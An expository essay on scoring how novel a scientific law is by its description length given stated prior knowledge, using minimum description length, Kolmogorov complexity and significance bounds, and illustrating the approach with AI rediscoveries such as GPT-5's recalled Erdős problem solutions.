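# Measuring the novelty of a scientific law by its description length given prior knowledge

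## Code lengths, prior knowledge and scientific laws

The description length of a scientific law is the number of bits needed to write it in a fixed code. That number depends on what the receiver already knows. If the sender and receiver share a textbook, a few bits are enough to identify a well-known law in it, but the sender has to spell out a law that nobody has written before. The number of bits needed given the textbook is the law's conditional description length, which can measure how new the law is relative to a stated body of knowledge.

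Suppose two AI systems each receive a table of measurements. The first outputs a formula from a standard physics textbook. The second outputs a formula that appears nowhere in the literature. Both formulas have ten symbols and both fit their data equally well, so no test of fit will separate them. Now send each formula to a physicist who owns the textbook. If the book has 1,000 numbered equations, the first formula takes only a pointer, a short code that picks one item from a shared list, and for 1,000 items that is about 10 bits. The second formula has no number. With an alphabet of sixteen symbols, each symbol takes 4 bits and the whole formula takes 40. (Strictly, one further bit has to tell the physicist which of the two methods is in use.)

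The textbook represents prior knowledge, B, which is the fixed body of science as of a given date. The sender and receiver both already have B, so it adds nothing to the message length. The law cost, L(H|B), is the number of bits needed to state a law H to someone who has B. Here it is 10 bits for the first formula and 40 for the second.

### Codes and probabilities

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to each message, and the sender and receiver must agree on it before they communicate. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives an example in which A is 0, B is 10, C is 110 and D is 111. This is a prefix code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another. A receiver reading 0111010110 from left to right can therefore split it only into A, D, A, B, C, without needing separators between codewords.

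A prefix code can have only a few short codewords. If 0 stands for A, every other codeword has to start with 1, which rules out half of all possible strings. In general, a codeword of l bits uses up a share 2^−l of the possible strings. By Kraft's inequality, the shares in a prefix code add up to at most 1, and any list of lengths that respects this limit belongs to some prefix code. Since probabilities add up to 1, a sender can give each message a share equal to its probability p by using a codeword of −log₂ p bits, rounded up where that is not a whole number. The quantity −log₂ p is also called surprisal.

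Bédard's example is a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. Reporting the winner by number takes 3 bits per race. Codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits for the first four horses and 6 bits for each of the others reduce the average to 2 bits, and no decodable code has a lower average. A sender who builds the codewords from wrong estimates of the chances uses more than 2 bits on average.

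A code length also implies a probability. A 40-bit codeword corresponds to a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, and a 10-bit pointer to about one in a thousand. Anyone who chooses a code for laws therefore assigns each law a prior probability, whether or not they mean to.

### Sending the law first, then the deviations

When the message is a table of data, the sender can list the readings one by one or use a two-part code, which consists of a law followed by the readings' deviations from it.

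A simple example has ten readings of a quantity y, at x = 1, 2, ..., 10, each a whole number between 0 and 1,023. Both parties know the x values. They also share a list of sixteen possible shapes for a law, including "no law", so naming the shape takes 4 bits. Six of the readings fall exactly on the line y = 90x + 40, and the other four miss it by 1. The slope and intercept, as whole numbers up to 255, take 8 bits each. The parties encode the deviations with a prefix code in which 0 takes 1 bit, +1 or −1 takes 3 bits, and anything else takes 12 bits (a 2-bit marker followed by the full 10-bit reading).

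| Shape | Bits for shape and parameters | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 4 | 100 | 104 |
| Constant | 14 | 109 | 123 |
| Straight line | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | at least 104 | 10 | at least 114 |

The straight line gives the shortest total code by 66 bits. The constant takes few bits to state but doesn't help, since nine of the ten readings still take 12 bits each. The polynomial can pass through any ten points, so a fixed-length code for its ten coefficients needs as many bits as the readings themselves. The precision of the parameters also matters. A sender who shortens the slope to 5 bits, so that it can only be a multiple of 8, saves 3 bits but then has to send at least seven of the ten readings at 12 bits each.

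Luck is a poor explanation for a message this short. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible tables but fewer than 2³⁹ messages of 38 bits or less, so in any code the parties fixed in advance, at most one table in 2⁶¹ can have so short a description. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) use the same count in *Algorithmic Information Theory* to show that the overwhelming majority of strings are nearly incompressible.

The rule of choosing the law with the smallest total is the minimum description length principle. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive it from Bayes's rule. The probability of a law H given data D is proportional to Pr(D|H) × P(H). Taking −log₂ turns the product into a sum:

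−log₂ Pr(D|H) − log₂ P(H)

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the data given the law, and the second is the number needed to encode the law, so the most probable law gives the shortest two-part message.

Several people arrived at versions of this idea. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, gave sequences prior probabilities according to the lengths of the computer inputs that produce them. Chris Wallace and his co-authors, who did not know of Solomonoff's work, developed a closely related method called minimum message length. Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle under its present name in 1978, and *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) reviews later work. Statisticians now often prefer refined versions built on universal codes, and *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls the two-part form "crude".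 For judging a law, the crude form has the clear advantage of counting the bits for the law separately from the bits for the data. This lets us compute a net saving, which is the number of bits the law takes off the data minus the number needed to state the law.

The line in the example took few bits to describe partly because "straight line" was already on the shared list of sixteen shapes, which is a small B. If the list had contained only "constant" and "no law", the sender would have needed extra bits to explain what a straight line is.

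### Kolmogorov complexity

The code lengths above depend on the choice of code. In the 1960s Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently looked for a measure that depends less on that choice, and all three used computer programs as the code. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A string of ten thousand 1s has a low K because a one-line loop prints it. The first million digits of π also have a low K because a short program can compute them. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because hardly any such list can be printed by a program much shorter than the list itself.

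The conditional form K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as a free input. If y already contains x, a very short program will do (copy the input). If y has no bearing on x, then K(x|y) is about as large as K(x). The difference

K(x) − K(x|y)

is the information that y holds about x, or the shared information. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, a translation of his Russian paper of 1965, defined it this way and illustrated it with a map. The map carries a good deal of information about a region, and the microstructure of its paper and ink carries none. (Grünwald and Vitányi condition on the shortest program for y in place of y itself, which makes the shared information symmetric up to a constant. With plain y, small logarithmic terms spoil the symmetry.)

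In the opening example, x is the law H and y is the prior knowledge B. With the example's simple codes standing in for K, the textbook formula takes 40 bits on its own and 10 bits given B, so it shares 30 bits with B. The new formula takes 40 bits with or without B, so it shares none. A known law with one exponent changed would take between 10 and 40 bits given B, since the sender could point to the old law and then describe the change.

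Kolmogorov also reported an early measurement of this kind, in which people supplied the prior knowledge. Counting every grammatically correct Russian text gives about 1.9 bits per character. At Moscow State University, people who knew the language, the style and the subject tried to guess how literary texts continued, and their guesses gave an upper estimate between 0.9 and 1.4 bits per character. Some people guessed better than others, so the same text had a different conditional description length for each guesser.

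### Why nobody can compute K

No program can compute K for every string. Bédard proves this by contradiction. Suppose such a program existed. Then a second program could use it to go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one whose K exceeds a million. If the second program's instructions take 5,000 bits and writing the number one million takes about 41 more, the whole program is about 5,041 bits long. Yet it prints a string that, by assumption, no program of a million bits or fewer can print.

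We can still approximate K from above. The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x), and a longer search may find a shorter program, but in general we can't tell whether we have found the shortest. In practice, researchers therefore choose a particular code and treat its lengths as upper bounds on K, up to the length of the decoder.

Sources differ on how good such bounds are. Grünwald and Vitányi say that, for many compressors, the compressed length is close to K for most strings of interest. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes many scientists as "strangely in denial" for believing that file compression utilities estimate K. Both can be right, because the first claim allows for exceptions such as the digits of π. A short program generates all of these digits, but an ordinary file compressor finds no pattern in them except that they are digits.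 Scientific laws are more like π than like typical text in this respect, since a formula can look unfamiliar and still follow from known science by a short derivation that the code does not cover.

A 10-bit description of a law given B therefore shows that the law's description length is small, but if the shortest description an assessor finds is 40 bits, the true length could be anything up to 40. Estimates of the shared information are even less reliable, because each is the difference of two such upper bounds and can be too high or too low. Kolmogorov noted another disadvantage, that K ignores how long the shortest program takes to run. Time-bounded description lengths are designed to address this.

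### The invariance theorem and a law of 40 bits

K also depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two general-purpose languages there is a constant C such that, for every string x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

This holds because the shortest program for x in the second language becomes a program for x in the first when we put an interpreter in front of it. The interpreter is written in the first language and runs programs of the second, and its length is all that is added. The same argument works in the other direction, so C is at most the length of the longer interpreter, whatever x is. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, credit the theorem to Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently, and describe Solomonoff's proof as an informal argument.

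The choice of language therefore matters little for long strings. Kolmogorov expected the complexities given by reasonable languages to differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", and he used the text of *War and Peace* as his example. The novel takes millions of bits to encode even when its text is predicted well, so a few hundred more or less make little difference. For a law of 40 bits, however, a few hundred bits are several times its whole length. Kolmogorov recognized this problem with very short strings and called it meaningless to ask how much information 0110 conveys about 1100. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) adds that the constant separating two languages can be arbitrarily large in practice.

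One can even choose the language to suit the law, as *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes. In a simple version, a new language uses the single bit 0 to mean "print the 40-bit formula" and 1 to mean "run the rest as a program in the old language". The new language is as general as the old. The formula's code shrinks from 40 bits to 1, and every other string takes one more bit than before. No string's complexity changes by more than 39 bits, so the invariance theorem still holds, but the law's novelty has almost vanished. *LT^2C^2* (2013) makes the general point that for any given sequence, there is some machine on which its complexity is minimal.

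More data does not remove the dependence on the list. With a thousand readings along the line in the earlier example, the line's advantage over "no law" would be so large that a shift of a few hundred bits would no longer matter to the comparison. But stating the shape of the law would still take 4 bits with that list and a different number with another.

Building a formula into the language is a useful way to represent users who already know that formula. More generally, suppose programs in one language receive B as an input that doesn't count toward their length, and a second language runs the same programs but has B built in. The complexity of H in the second language is then exactly K(H|B) in the first. An assessor can therefore supply prior knowledge as an input or as part of the language, and the arbitrary constant becomes a stated assumption about who knows what.

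The equivalence also means that an assessor can add prior knowledge without declaring it, because the operators and function names in a notation count as prior knowledge just as a textbook does. Suppose an assessor declares a B that stops before 1900 but writes laws in a notation with a ready-made symbol for x³/(eˣ − 1). Planck's radiation law of 1900 has that form, so its description will be very short, although nothing in the declared B contains it.

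### Laws as short programs

The idea that laws are economical summaries is older than computers. Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017), in *Compressibility, laws of nature, initial conditions and complexity*, trace it to the physicist Ernst Mach, who observed that anyone with the law of refraction and a table of refractive indices doesn't need to record individual cases of bent light. Solomonoff put the idea in computational terms, describing laws as summaries of large amounts of data that can each be turned into a compact code for the data they summarize.

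In *Kolmogorov complexity as a hidden factor of scientific discourse*, Manin (2013) argued that basic theories from Ptolemy to the present have two parts. The laws have low Kolmogorov complexity, while the initial conditions and other observed particulars can grow without limit. Newton's law of gravitation and his law of motion fit on one line, but to predict where the planets will be, an astronomer also needs their masses and their positions and velocities at some moment. Manin compared the law to a program and the observations to its input. He called this a metaphor, though one that leads to a precise measure.

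Manin's examples also show that a law can fit the data well without being short. Ptolemy placed the planets on circles that move along other circles, and took the radii and speeds from observation. Manin points out that later mathematics allows arbitrarily many such circles, in what is now called a Fourier series. With enough circles the scheme can follow almost any path, much as the ninth-degree polynomial can pass through any ten points, but each circle adds more numbers to send. Fundamental laws can also be long. The central formula of the Standard Model of particle physics, which Manin prints in full, is far longer than any formula in a college course.

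Chibbaro and Vulpiani object that laws are more than compression, and their main evidence comes from chaotic systems. Their example is the rule "double the number and drop the whole part", applied repeatedly to a starting value between 0 and 1. In binary, each step shifts the digits one place to the left. The rule is very short, but each further step depends on another digit of the starting value, so a sender must supply about T digits for the receiver to reproduce T steps. For most starting values, those digits have no pattern.

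The objection is right about the starting value, but the rule can still compress the data a great deal. Suppose an instrument records each of 100 successive values to 10 binary digits. The plain list takes 1,000 bits. Successive readings share nine of their ten digits, so a sender who uses the rule needs only 109 digits, plus the few bits for the rule. If the instrument records only the first digit of each value, the plain list takes 100 bits, the starting value also takes 100, and the rule saves nothing. The same true law saves nearly 900 bits with the first instrument and none with the second, although stating it takes the same number of bits in both cases.

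## What to compute: the cost of a law and the savings it brings

An assessment of a law needs two numbers, because a law can be new without being true and true without being new. The first number is L(H|B), the cost of stating the law H given the prior knowledge B. The second is the net saving on a set of data D:

L(D|B) − L(H|B) − L(D|H,B)

L(D|B) is the length of the data in the baseline code, the best code that uses only laws already written in B. L(D|H,B) is the length of the data when the receiver also has the law H.

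An early version of this score comes from inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning in which programs learn logical rules from examples and background knowledge. Muggleton, Srinivasan and Bain (1992), in *Compression, Significance, and Accuracy*, objected that the significance tests then in use did not account for the relevance of the background knowledge. They scored a rule by how much it compressed the examples given that knowledge. In three domains, positive compression identified more of the significant rules than the other tests did, and the noise they had deliberately added appeared as incompressible data. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* (2024), also in inductive logic programming, interprets the score in Bayesian terms. If code length sets the prior probabilities, a hypothesis that compresses the examples by k bits is 2^k times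 as probable as a plain list of them.

### Two hundred measurements

Suppose we have 200 measurements, each recorded to the nearest whole unit, and B predicts only that they scatter around zero in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 16 units. The average surprisal of a measurement is then log₂ 16 = 4 bits, plus a constant 2.05 bits for the Gaussian shape. The total is 6.05 bits per measurement, or about 1,209 bits for all 200.

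A proposed law predicts part of each reading and leaves deviations with a standard deviation of 8 units. Each deviation takes log₂ 8 + 2.05 bits, one bit less than before, so halving the spread saves 200 bits on 200 readings. The instrument's precision does not affect this saving, because one more decimal place would add about 3.3 bits to every reading under both codes.

Describing the law uses up some of those 200 bits. Suppose the formula takes 45 bits to spell out symbol by symbol and has two numbers to fit, a coefficient and the new spread. With N readings, the uncertainty in a typical parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the number of values worth distinguishing grows like √N, and naming one of them takes only about ½ log₂ N bits. For 200 readings, that is roughly 4 bits per parameter. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* gives the general form, (k/2) log₂ N for k parameters,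 plus a constant that does not grow with N. The constant depends on the range of values that the sender and receiver allow. It hardly matters for a million readings, but it is worth working out when the formula takes only 45 bits.

The law cost is 45 + 8 = 53 bits, and the net saving is 1,209 − 53 − 1,009 = 147 bits. If the formula were one of a thousand numbered laws in B, a 10-bit pointer would replace the 45 bits, and the law cost would be 18 bits.

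The table sets this new law beside three other candidates.

| Candidate | Data in the baseline code | Law cost | Data once the law is known | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known law that fits | 1,027 | 18 | 1,009 | 0 |
| New law that fits | 1,209 | 53 | 1,009 | 147 |
| New formula that is false | 1,209 | 53 | 1,208 | −52 |
| Random string | 1,209 | 200 | 1,209 | −200 |

The known law describes a different table of readings, which the textbook already explains. The baseline for this table is shorter because the baseline code also uses the law, and needs the same 18 bits to select and fit it. Announcing the law again therefore saves 0 bits. The false formula shortens the description of the data by about 1 bit, because its two fitted numbers can follow the noise a little. The random string is a record of 200 coin tosses that somebody offers as a law. Describing it takes about 200 bits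 in almost any code that the parties could have agreed on beforehand, because hardly any such string can be compressed.

Law cost alone would rank the random string first, and it can't separate the true new law from the false one. Net saving alone picks out the new law here, but only because there are 200 readings. The new law saves one bit per reading, so with about 51 readings the saving would only equal the law cost, and the net saving would be zero, the same as for the known law. The two would still differ in law cost, which is about 51 bits for the new law and 16 for the known one.

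Large tables cause the opposite problem. A small correction to a textbook law that trims the spread by 5 percent would save only 0.07 bits per reading, but over 20,000 readings that comes to nearly 1,500 bits, ten times what the new law saved, and the correction might take only 15 bits to state. Net saving shows whether the data contain a regularity that B does not cover, and law cost shows how much had to be written down to capture it. It is therefore sensible to require a clearly positive net saving first, and to read the law cost as a measure of novelty only for candidates that pass.

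An assessor can easily use B to shorten the statement of the law but forget to use it in the baseline. Restating the known law would then score 1,209 − 18 − 1,009 = 182 bits, more than the 147 for discovering the new one.

### How good the baseline should be

A milder form of the same mistake is to use B carelessly when constructing the baseline. Suppose B contains a law that nobody had thought to try on the 200 readings, and this law leaves a spread of 10 units where the first baseline left 16. The deviations now take about 1,074 bits, and selecting and fitting the old law takes 18 more. Against this baseline of 1,092 bits, the new law's net saving falls from 147 bits to 30. Someone other than the new law's proposer should look for such a baseline, because the proposer has no incentive to find it.

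It is tempting to conclude that the baseline should be as good as possible, and that the ideal would be the Kolmogorov complexity K(D|B). But against that baseline no law saves anything. Take the shortest program that prints H given B, and the shortest program that prints D given H and B. Run the first, feed its output to the second, and the pair prints D from B alone. The shortest program for D given B can't be longer than this pair, so

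K(D|B) ≤ K(H|B) + K(D|H,B) + c

where c is the length of the few instructions that join the two programs. (This holds for programs that mark their own ends. For others there is a small logarithmic term as well.) Moving the terms to one side shows that the ideal net saving is never more than c, for any law whatever.

Vitányi and Li state the inequality without B, but the argument is the same with it. They also point out that an empty hypothesis reaches the limit, because the shortest program for the data works without it, and that a hypothesis containing all the data does too. A true and illuminating law can at best tie with these two. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the version for probabilistic laws, in which K(x) is at most −log₂ P(x) + K(P), up to a constant, for any computable probability model P.

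In the example, the new law and the deviations together take 1,062 bits, so the shortest program for the table is at most about that long. This was true even before anyone had thought of the law. The baseline code took 1,209 bits only because nobody had written the law down. An ideal baseline, the shortest possible program, would already include every law that could ever be found, so no new law could save any bits. Limiting the computing time doesn't solve this problem, because the short program can contain the 45-bit formula instead of searching for it.

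The baseline therefore has to be what science has actually written down by the date of B. The baseline code may pick any law in B, fit its parameters as well as possible and send the deviations. It may not make up new formulas. (Which publications belong in B is a separate decision.)

The last term of the net saving, L(D|H,B), needs a similar restriction. It should be the length of the data under the probabilities that H assigns, because a program that is free to ignore the law makes a bad law look as good as a right one. In another of Vitányi and Li's examples, a coin is tossed n times and lands heads every time. Under the hypothesis that the coin is fair, the record has probability 2^−n and takes n bits. But the shortest program that prints the record given this hypothesis ignores the hypothesis and prints "heads" n times, which takes only about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits. For a thousand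 tosses, that is about 17 bits (plus a constant), compared with 1,000 for the fair-coin code.

### How large a saving rules out luck

A positive net saving could still arise by chance, but the no-hypercompression inequality limits how often that happens. If the baseline is the true source of the data, any other code fixed in advance will save k bits or more relative to it with probability at most 2^−k.

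To prove this, let p(x) be the baseline's probability for a table x, so that the baseline code takes −log₂ p(x) bits, and let L(x) be the length in bits of the same table in the rival code. If the rival saves at least k bits on x, then p(x) is at most 2^−k × 2^−L(x). By Kraft's inequality, the terms 2^−L(x) add up to at most 1 over all such tables, so the baseline gives these tables a total probability of at most 2^−k.

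Bloem and de Rooij (2018) turn the inequality into a significance test in *A tutorial on MDL hypothesis testing for graph analysis*. A saving of 10 bits has a probability below one in a thousand, 20 bits below one in a million, and 30 bits below one in a billion. For the 147 bits in the table, the upper limit is about one in 10⁴⁴.

Only the code must be fixed in advance. The sender may look at the data, try as many formulas as they like and transmit the best one, provided the code had a codeword for each formula from the start and the message length includes the codeword they use. The sender and receiver can't add a short codeword for the winning formula after seeing the data. Suppose a system tries a million formulas on pure noise. The best-fitting one may well shorten the encoding of the data by close to 20 bits, but identifying one formula out of a million also takes about 20 bits, which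 cancels the gain. Bloem and de Rooij make the same point about cliques, groups of nodes in a network that all link to one another. An analyst can test any number of cliques without the usual correction for multiple tests, because the message length already includes the bits that identify the clique used.

Strictly, the inequality applies only when the baseline is a single fixed probability distribution. A real B holds many laws with adjustable parameters, and any of them might be the true source of the data. Bloem and de Rooij's remedy is to let the baseline use its best-fitting law and parameters without counting the bits needed to specify them. The result is shorter than any baseline code that counts those bits, so a new law that still saves k bits against it saves at least k bits against every law in B. In the example with the 10-unit spread, this removes 18 bits from the baseline and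 reduces the net saving from 30 bits to 12. The chance of saving that much by luck is at most about one in 4,000. That would satisfy most journals, but it is far from one in 10⁴⁴, and the difference is due entirely to the baseline.

*Testing maximum entropy models with e-values* (Giuffrida, Garlaschelli and Grünwald, 2025) connects code lengths to e-values, a newer statistical tool. An e-value is a non-negative score whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so the probability that it exceeds 1,000, for example, is at most one in a thousand. With a single fixed distribution as the baseline, 2 to the power of the net saving is an e-value. E-values from independent batches of data can be multiplied, so the savings add up, and the guarantee holds even if the assessor decides to collect a second batch only after seeing the first. The law's code length isn't subtracted again for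 the second batch, because the law is fixed by then. If the baseline has fitted parameters, the paper shows that the guarantee holds only when the baseline averages over its parameters with one particular weighting, which depends on the rival code. This weighting can be computed exactly for some models. In many others there is no practical way to find it, but the generous baseline, though cruder, is always available.

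A large saving refutes the baseline but does not prove the law. *Safe Testing* (2019) cites an experiment in which Ryabko and Monarev ran the output of standard random number generators through ordinary compression programs such as zip. The output shrank substantially, which showed that the bits were not random, but not that the generators work the way zip does.

When a scientific law is tested, the saving may come from some other part of the new code. If the baseline uses a Gaussian for the deviations and the new code uses a distribution with heavier tails, the new code may be shorter because it encodes a few outlying readings more efficiently, even if the formula contributes nothing. Bloem and de Rooij advise using the baseline's code for everything except the pattern under test. In the example, both codes use Gaussians, so the saving must come from the formula and its fitted spread. An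 assessor can go further by letting the baseline refit its spread too.

### Compression progress

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), a paper on artificial curiosity, proposes a reward closely related to the net saving. A learning agent is rewarded for each improvement in its ability to compress what it has observed so far. The reward is the length of the agent's history under its old compressor minus the length under its new one. Schmidhuber requires both compressors to work on the same history, since otherwise a change in the data could be mistaken for an improvement in understanding. The reward equals the net saving if the length includes the compressor's own program, the old compressor uses only the laws in B, and the new one adds H.

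Schmidhuber wanted a notion of novelty that differs from surprisal. An agent sitting in the dark makes no progress because its input is already perfectly predictable. An agent in front of a screen of white noise receives input with the highest possible surprisal, but it makes no progress either, because the noise has no pattern to learn. Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large gain in compression, and his examples are from physics. Newton's law of gravity shortens the record of many falling objects. General relativity allowed further compression by accounting for deviations that Newton's law did not explain. If B already contains Newton's law, the net saving from general relativity counts only the compression of those deviations.

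The two measures differ in whose knowledge sets the starting point. Schmidhuber's old compressor reflects what one observer knows at one moment. A student or AI system that starts without Kepler's laws and works them out from a table of planetary positions makes progress by that standard. But if B contains modern astronomy, the net saving is zero. To credit the result as a rediscovery, an assessor has to compute the saving twice, once with public science as B and once with the prior knowledge of the student or system as B.

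Schmidhuber also describes a variant that counts computing time as well as length, adding one bit each time a program's running time doubles. Under that rule, a law could bring a saving by making known predictions faster to compute, even if it did not shorten the description of the data.

### Scoring laws without any prior knowledge

Writing down B takes work, and people will argue about what belongs in it, so a score that needs no B would be far more convenient for a system that generates hundreds of candidate laws. Mao and Zou (2026) make the best case for such a score in *Minimum Description Length Unsupervisedly Separates Law-Grade from Statistical-Grade Knowledge*. Their system reads public archives of measurements, such as planetary positions, spectral lines and crystal dimensions, and proposes formulas that relate one measured quantity to another. It had accepted 252 relations because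 they predicted data held back from the fitting. Mao and Zou then ranked all 252 by a compression ratio, which is the number of bits needed to encode the data without any law divided by the number needed to encode the formula and the data's deviations from it.

Eight relations had a ratio above 1.5. Four were the vis-viva relation, which links the speed of an orbiting body to its distance from the Sun, for Mercury, Mars, Venus and Jupiter. Two were forms of the Rydberg formula for the spectral lines of hydrogen. The other two were identities, one between two measurements of the same spectral quantity and one for the volume of a crystal's unit cell. Before ranking the 252 relations, the authors had labelled 13 as known laws or identities (their printed list adds up to 14), and the top eight were all labelled. They put the probability of this happening by chance at 3.6 × 10⁻¹², but this counts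 four copies of one orbital law as independent successes. When they merged repeated forms, 62 relations remained, with all four labelled ones at the top, and the probability rose to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶.

The ratio therefore sorts relations by how exact they are relative to the precision of the record, without using a list of known laws. The crystal identity scores 2.19, above the orbital law for Mars, although it is closer to geometry than to a law of nature. The Gutenberg–Richter relation between the sizes and numbers of earthquakes is a well-established law, but it is statistical and scores only 1.24. Mao and Zou acknowledge that a true law would rank low if the measurements were noisy.

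The ratio contains no information about novelty. Every relation in the top group was already in the textbooks, so with those textbooks as B, each has a law cost of little more than a pointer and a net saving of zero. *Pre-Registered Genesis Accounting for Recursive Self-Improvement* (Mao and Zou, 2026), a companion paper on the same system, describes how the system arrived at the 1/n² form of the hydrogen levels and states, "We claim no discovery novelty."

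The hydrogen case also shows how the answer changes with B. The system's standard library held five simple transformations of a variable, including the inverse and the square but not the inverse square. The best of the five failed badly on held-out data, while 1/n² fitted almost perfectly. The form was new relative to that library and saved a great deal, but it was a rediscovery relative to a physics textbook. In the first version of the test, the authors had obtained the level numbers n by running the Rydberg formula backwards on the measured wavelengths, so the data already contained the law and a perfect fit was guaranteed. Any assessor should look for this flaw. The authors noticed it in an audit and repeated the test with level numbers from spectroscopists' labels. The result held, and a fit to levels up to 7 predicted levels 8 and 9 to about one part in a million.

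Mao and Zou also conclude from the ranking that 216 of the 252 relations (86 percent) compress nothing and that good prediction "buys almost no compression". The second claim results from measuring compression as a ratio, which depends on how precisely the data are recorded, even though the number of bits saved does not. They record every quantity in steps of one millionth of its standard deviation, which takes about 22 bits per sample without a law. A relation with an R² of 0.9, meaning that it accounts for 90 percent of the variance, cuts the variance of the deviations to a tenth and so saves half of log₂ 10, or 1.66 bits, per sample. The ratio is only 1.06 because nearly all of the 22 bits record digits that no relation of this quality could predict. With steps of one thousandth, the relation would save the same 1.66 bits from a baseline of 12 bits, and the ratio would be about 1.16 before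 counting the bits needed to state the formula.

For the 216 relations with a ratio of 1.0 or less, the claim holds for the existing data, apart from small savings that rounding might hide. The system usually required an R² of at least 0.5, which saves at least half a bit per sample, so in most of these cases the formula and its parameters must have taken at least as many bits to describe as the relation saved. More samples could change that, since the formula's description stays the same length and the parameters' description grows only with the logarithm of the sample size.

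The claim fails for the relation with an R² of 0.9. The ratio of 1.06 implies a saving of about 1.2 bits per sample after subtracting the bits needed to state the formula. Over 200 samples, that is a net saving of roughly 250 bits against a baseline with no law, more than the new law in the table saved. The probability of saving that much by chance is at most 2⁻²⁵⁰.

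## Choosing whose knowledge counts as prior

Physicists already knew the 1/n² form of the hydrogen levels, but it was new to the library of Mao and Zou's system. The law's description length L(H|B) shows whether it is new to the world if B is public science. When B is instead the system's own knowledge, L(H|B) shows whether the system could have recalled the law or had to work it out.

Neither number determines the other, so an assessment needs both. The table uses a formula that takes 45 bits to spell out and 10 bits to point to. Each cell lists the law's description length given public science first, then its length given the system's own knowledge.

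| | The system already had the law | The system did not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Public science has the law | Recall (10, 10) | Rediscovery (10, 45) |
| Public science does not have it | Private knowledge (45, 10) | New law (45, 45) |

The user's knowledge does not appear in the table, although it is often what makes a result feel new. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes an example. Like most of the paper's cases, it concerns a theorem, so there is no data to compress, but the question of who already knew the result is the same. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how few parity checks (the equations that define a code) a certain kind of error-correcting code can have, which they had wondered about for years. After several faulty arguments, the model gave an elegant proof of a lower bound. The two users then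 learned that Noga Alon had posted the same bound nearly three years earlier, with an identical proof. The result was new to them, but GPT-5 had almost certainly recalled it.

Sébastien Bubeck's experiment in that collection looks more like rediscovery. He gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper on gradient descent, which proved a property for step sizes up to 1 in suitable units, and the model extended the proof to 1.5. A second version of the paper, already public, had reached 1.75, the best possible. Bubeck argued that the model had not recalled this result, because the paper was too recent for the training data, the reasoning trace showed no web search, and the model's proof differed from the one in the second version. The 1.5 result is new if B stops at the first version, but not if B includes the second, which contains a stronger theorem.

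Private knowledge is difficult to account for because it does not appear in the literature. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz found that GPT-5 Pro correctly predicted how a treatment would affect engineered immune cells, a result that Unutmaz's laboratory had confirmed but not published. Presumably the model had no access to the laboratory's records. If it had trained on them, its answer would still have looked new to anyone checking the literature, although the laboratory would have deserved the credit. A system that keeps a memory can also acquire private knowledge from its own earlier runs. The assessor should therefore fix the system's prior knowledge at the moment before the run, and include its training data, its memory and any files it can open.

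Outsiders can rarely check what a model was trained on. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in the plane that had stood for 80 years. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* quotes Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing, objecting that the company disclosed nothing about the training data or the prompts. Mathematicians could confirm that the idea was new to them, but they had no direct way to check what the model had seen. Testing a model trained only on texts from before a given date avoids part of this problem.

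### The Erdős problems that GPT-5 "solved"

In October 2025, OpenAI staff publicly confused two candidates for B: the published literature and the list of solved problems on the website Erdős Problems. The site is the mathematician Thomas Bloom's collection of questions posed by Paul Erdős, each marked as open or solved. According to Scientific American, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, had been using ChatGPT to check the literature. He gave it a screenshot of problem 339, and it found a published solution on the first attempt.

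eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) gives the sequence of posts that followed. On October 12, Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "solved" the problem "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". Mark Sellke, also at OpenAI, then reported that the model had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, turned this into "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", since "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no paper with a solution. Weil deleted the post, and The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted their mistake.

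In the collection by Bubeck and colleagues, Sawhney and Sellke list the ten as solutions found in earlier publications. They had told GPT-5 to search the internet for a solution to every problem, even though the problems were labeled open. All ten solutions were new relative to the website's list of solved problems, but none was new relative to the literature. They count as recall because GPT-5 had read them during the run.

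A law can be in the literature without any obvious search finding it. The solution to Erdős problem 515 follows from a paper that covers a more general kind of function and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. Problem 1043 was solved in a brief remark between two theorems, and most of the work behind the remark was in another paper, in German. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them, which understates how difficult the search was.

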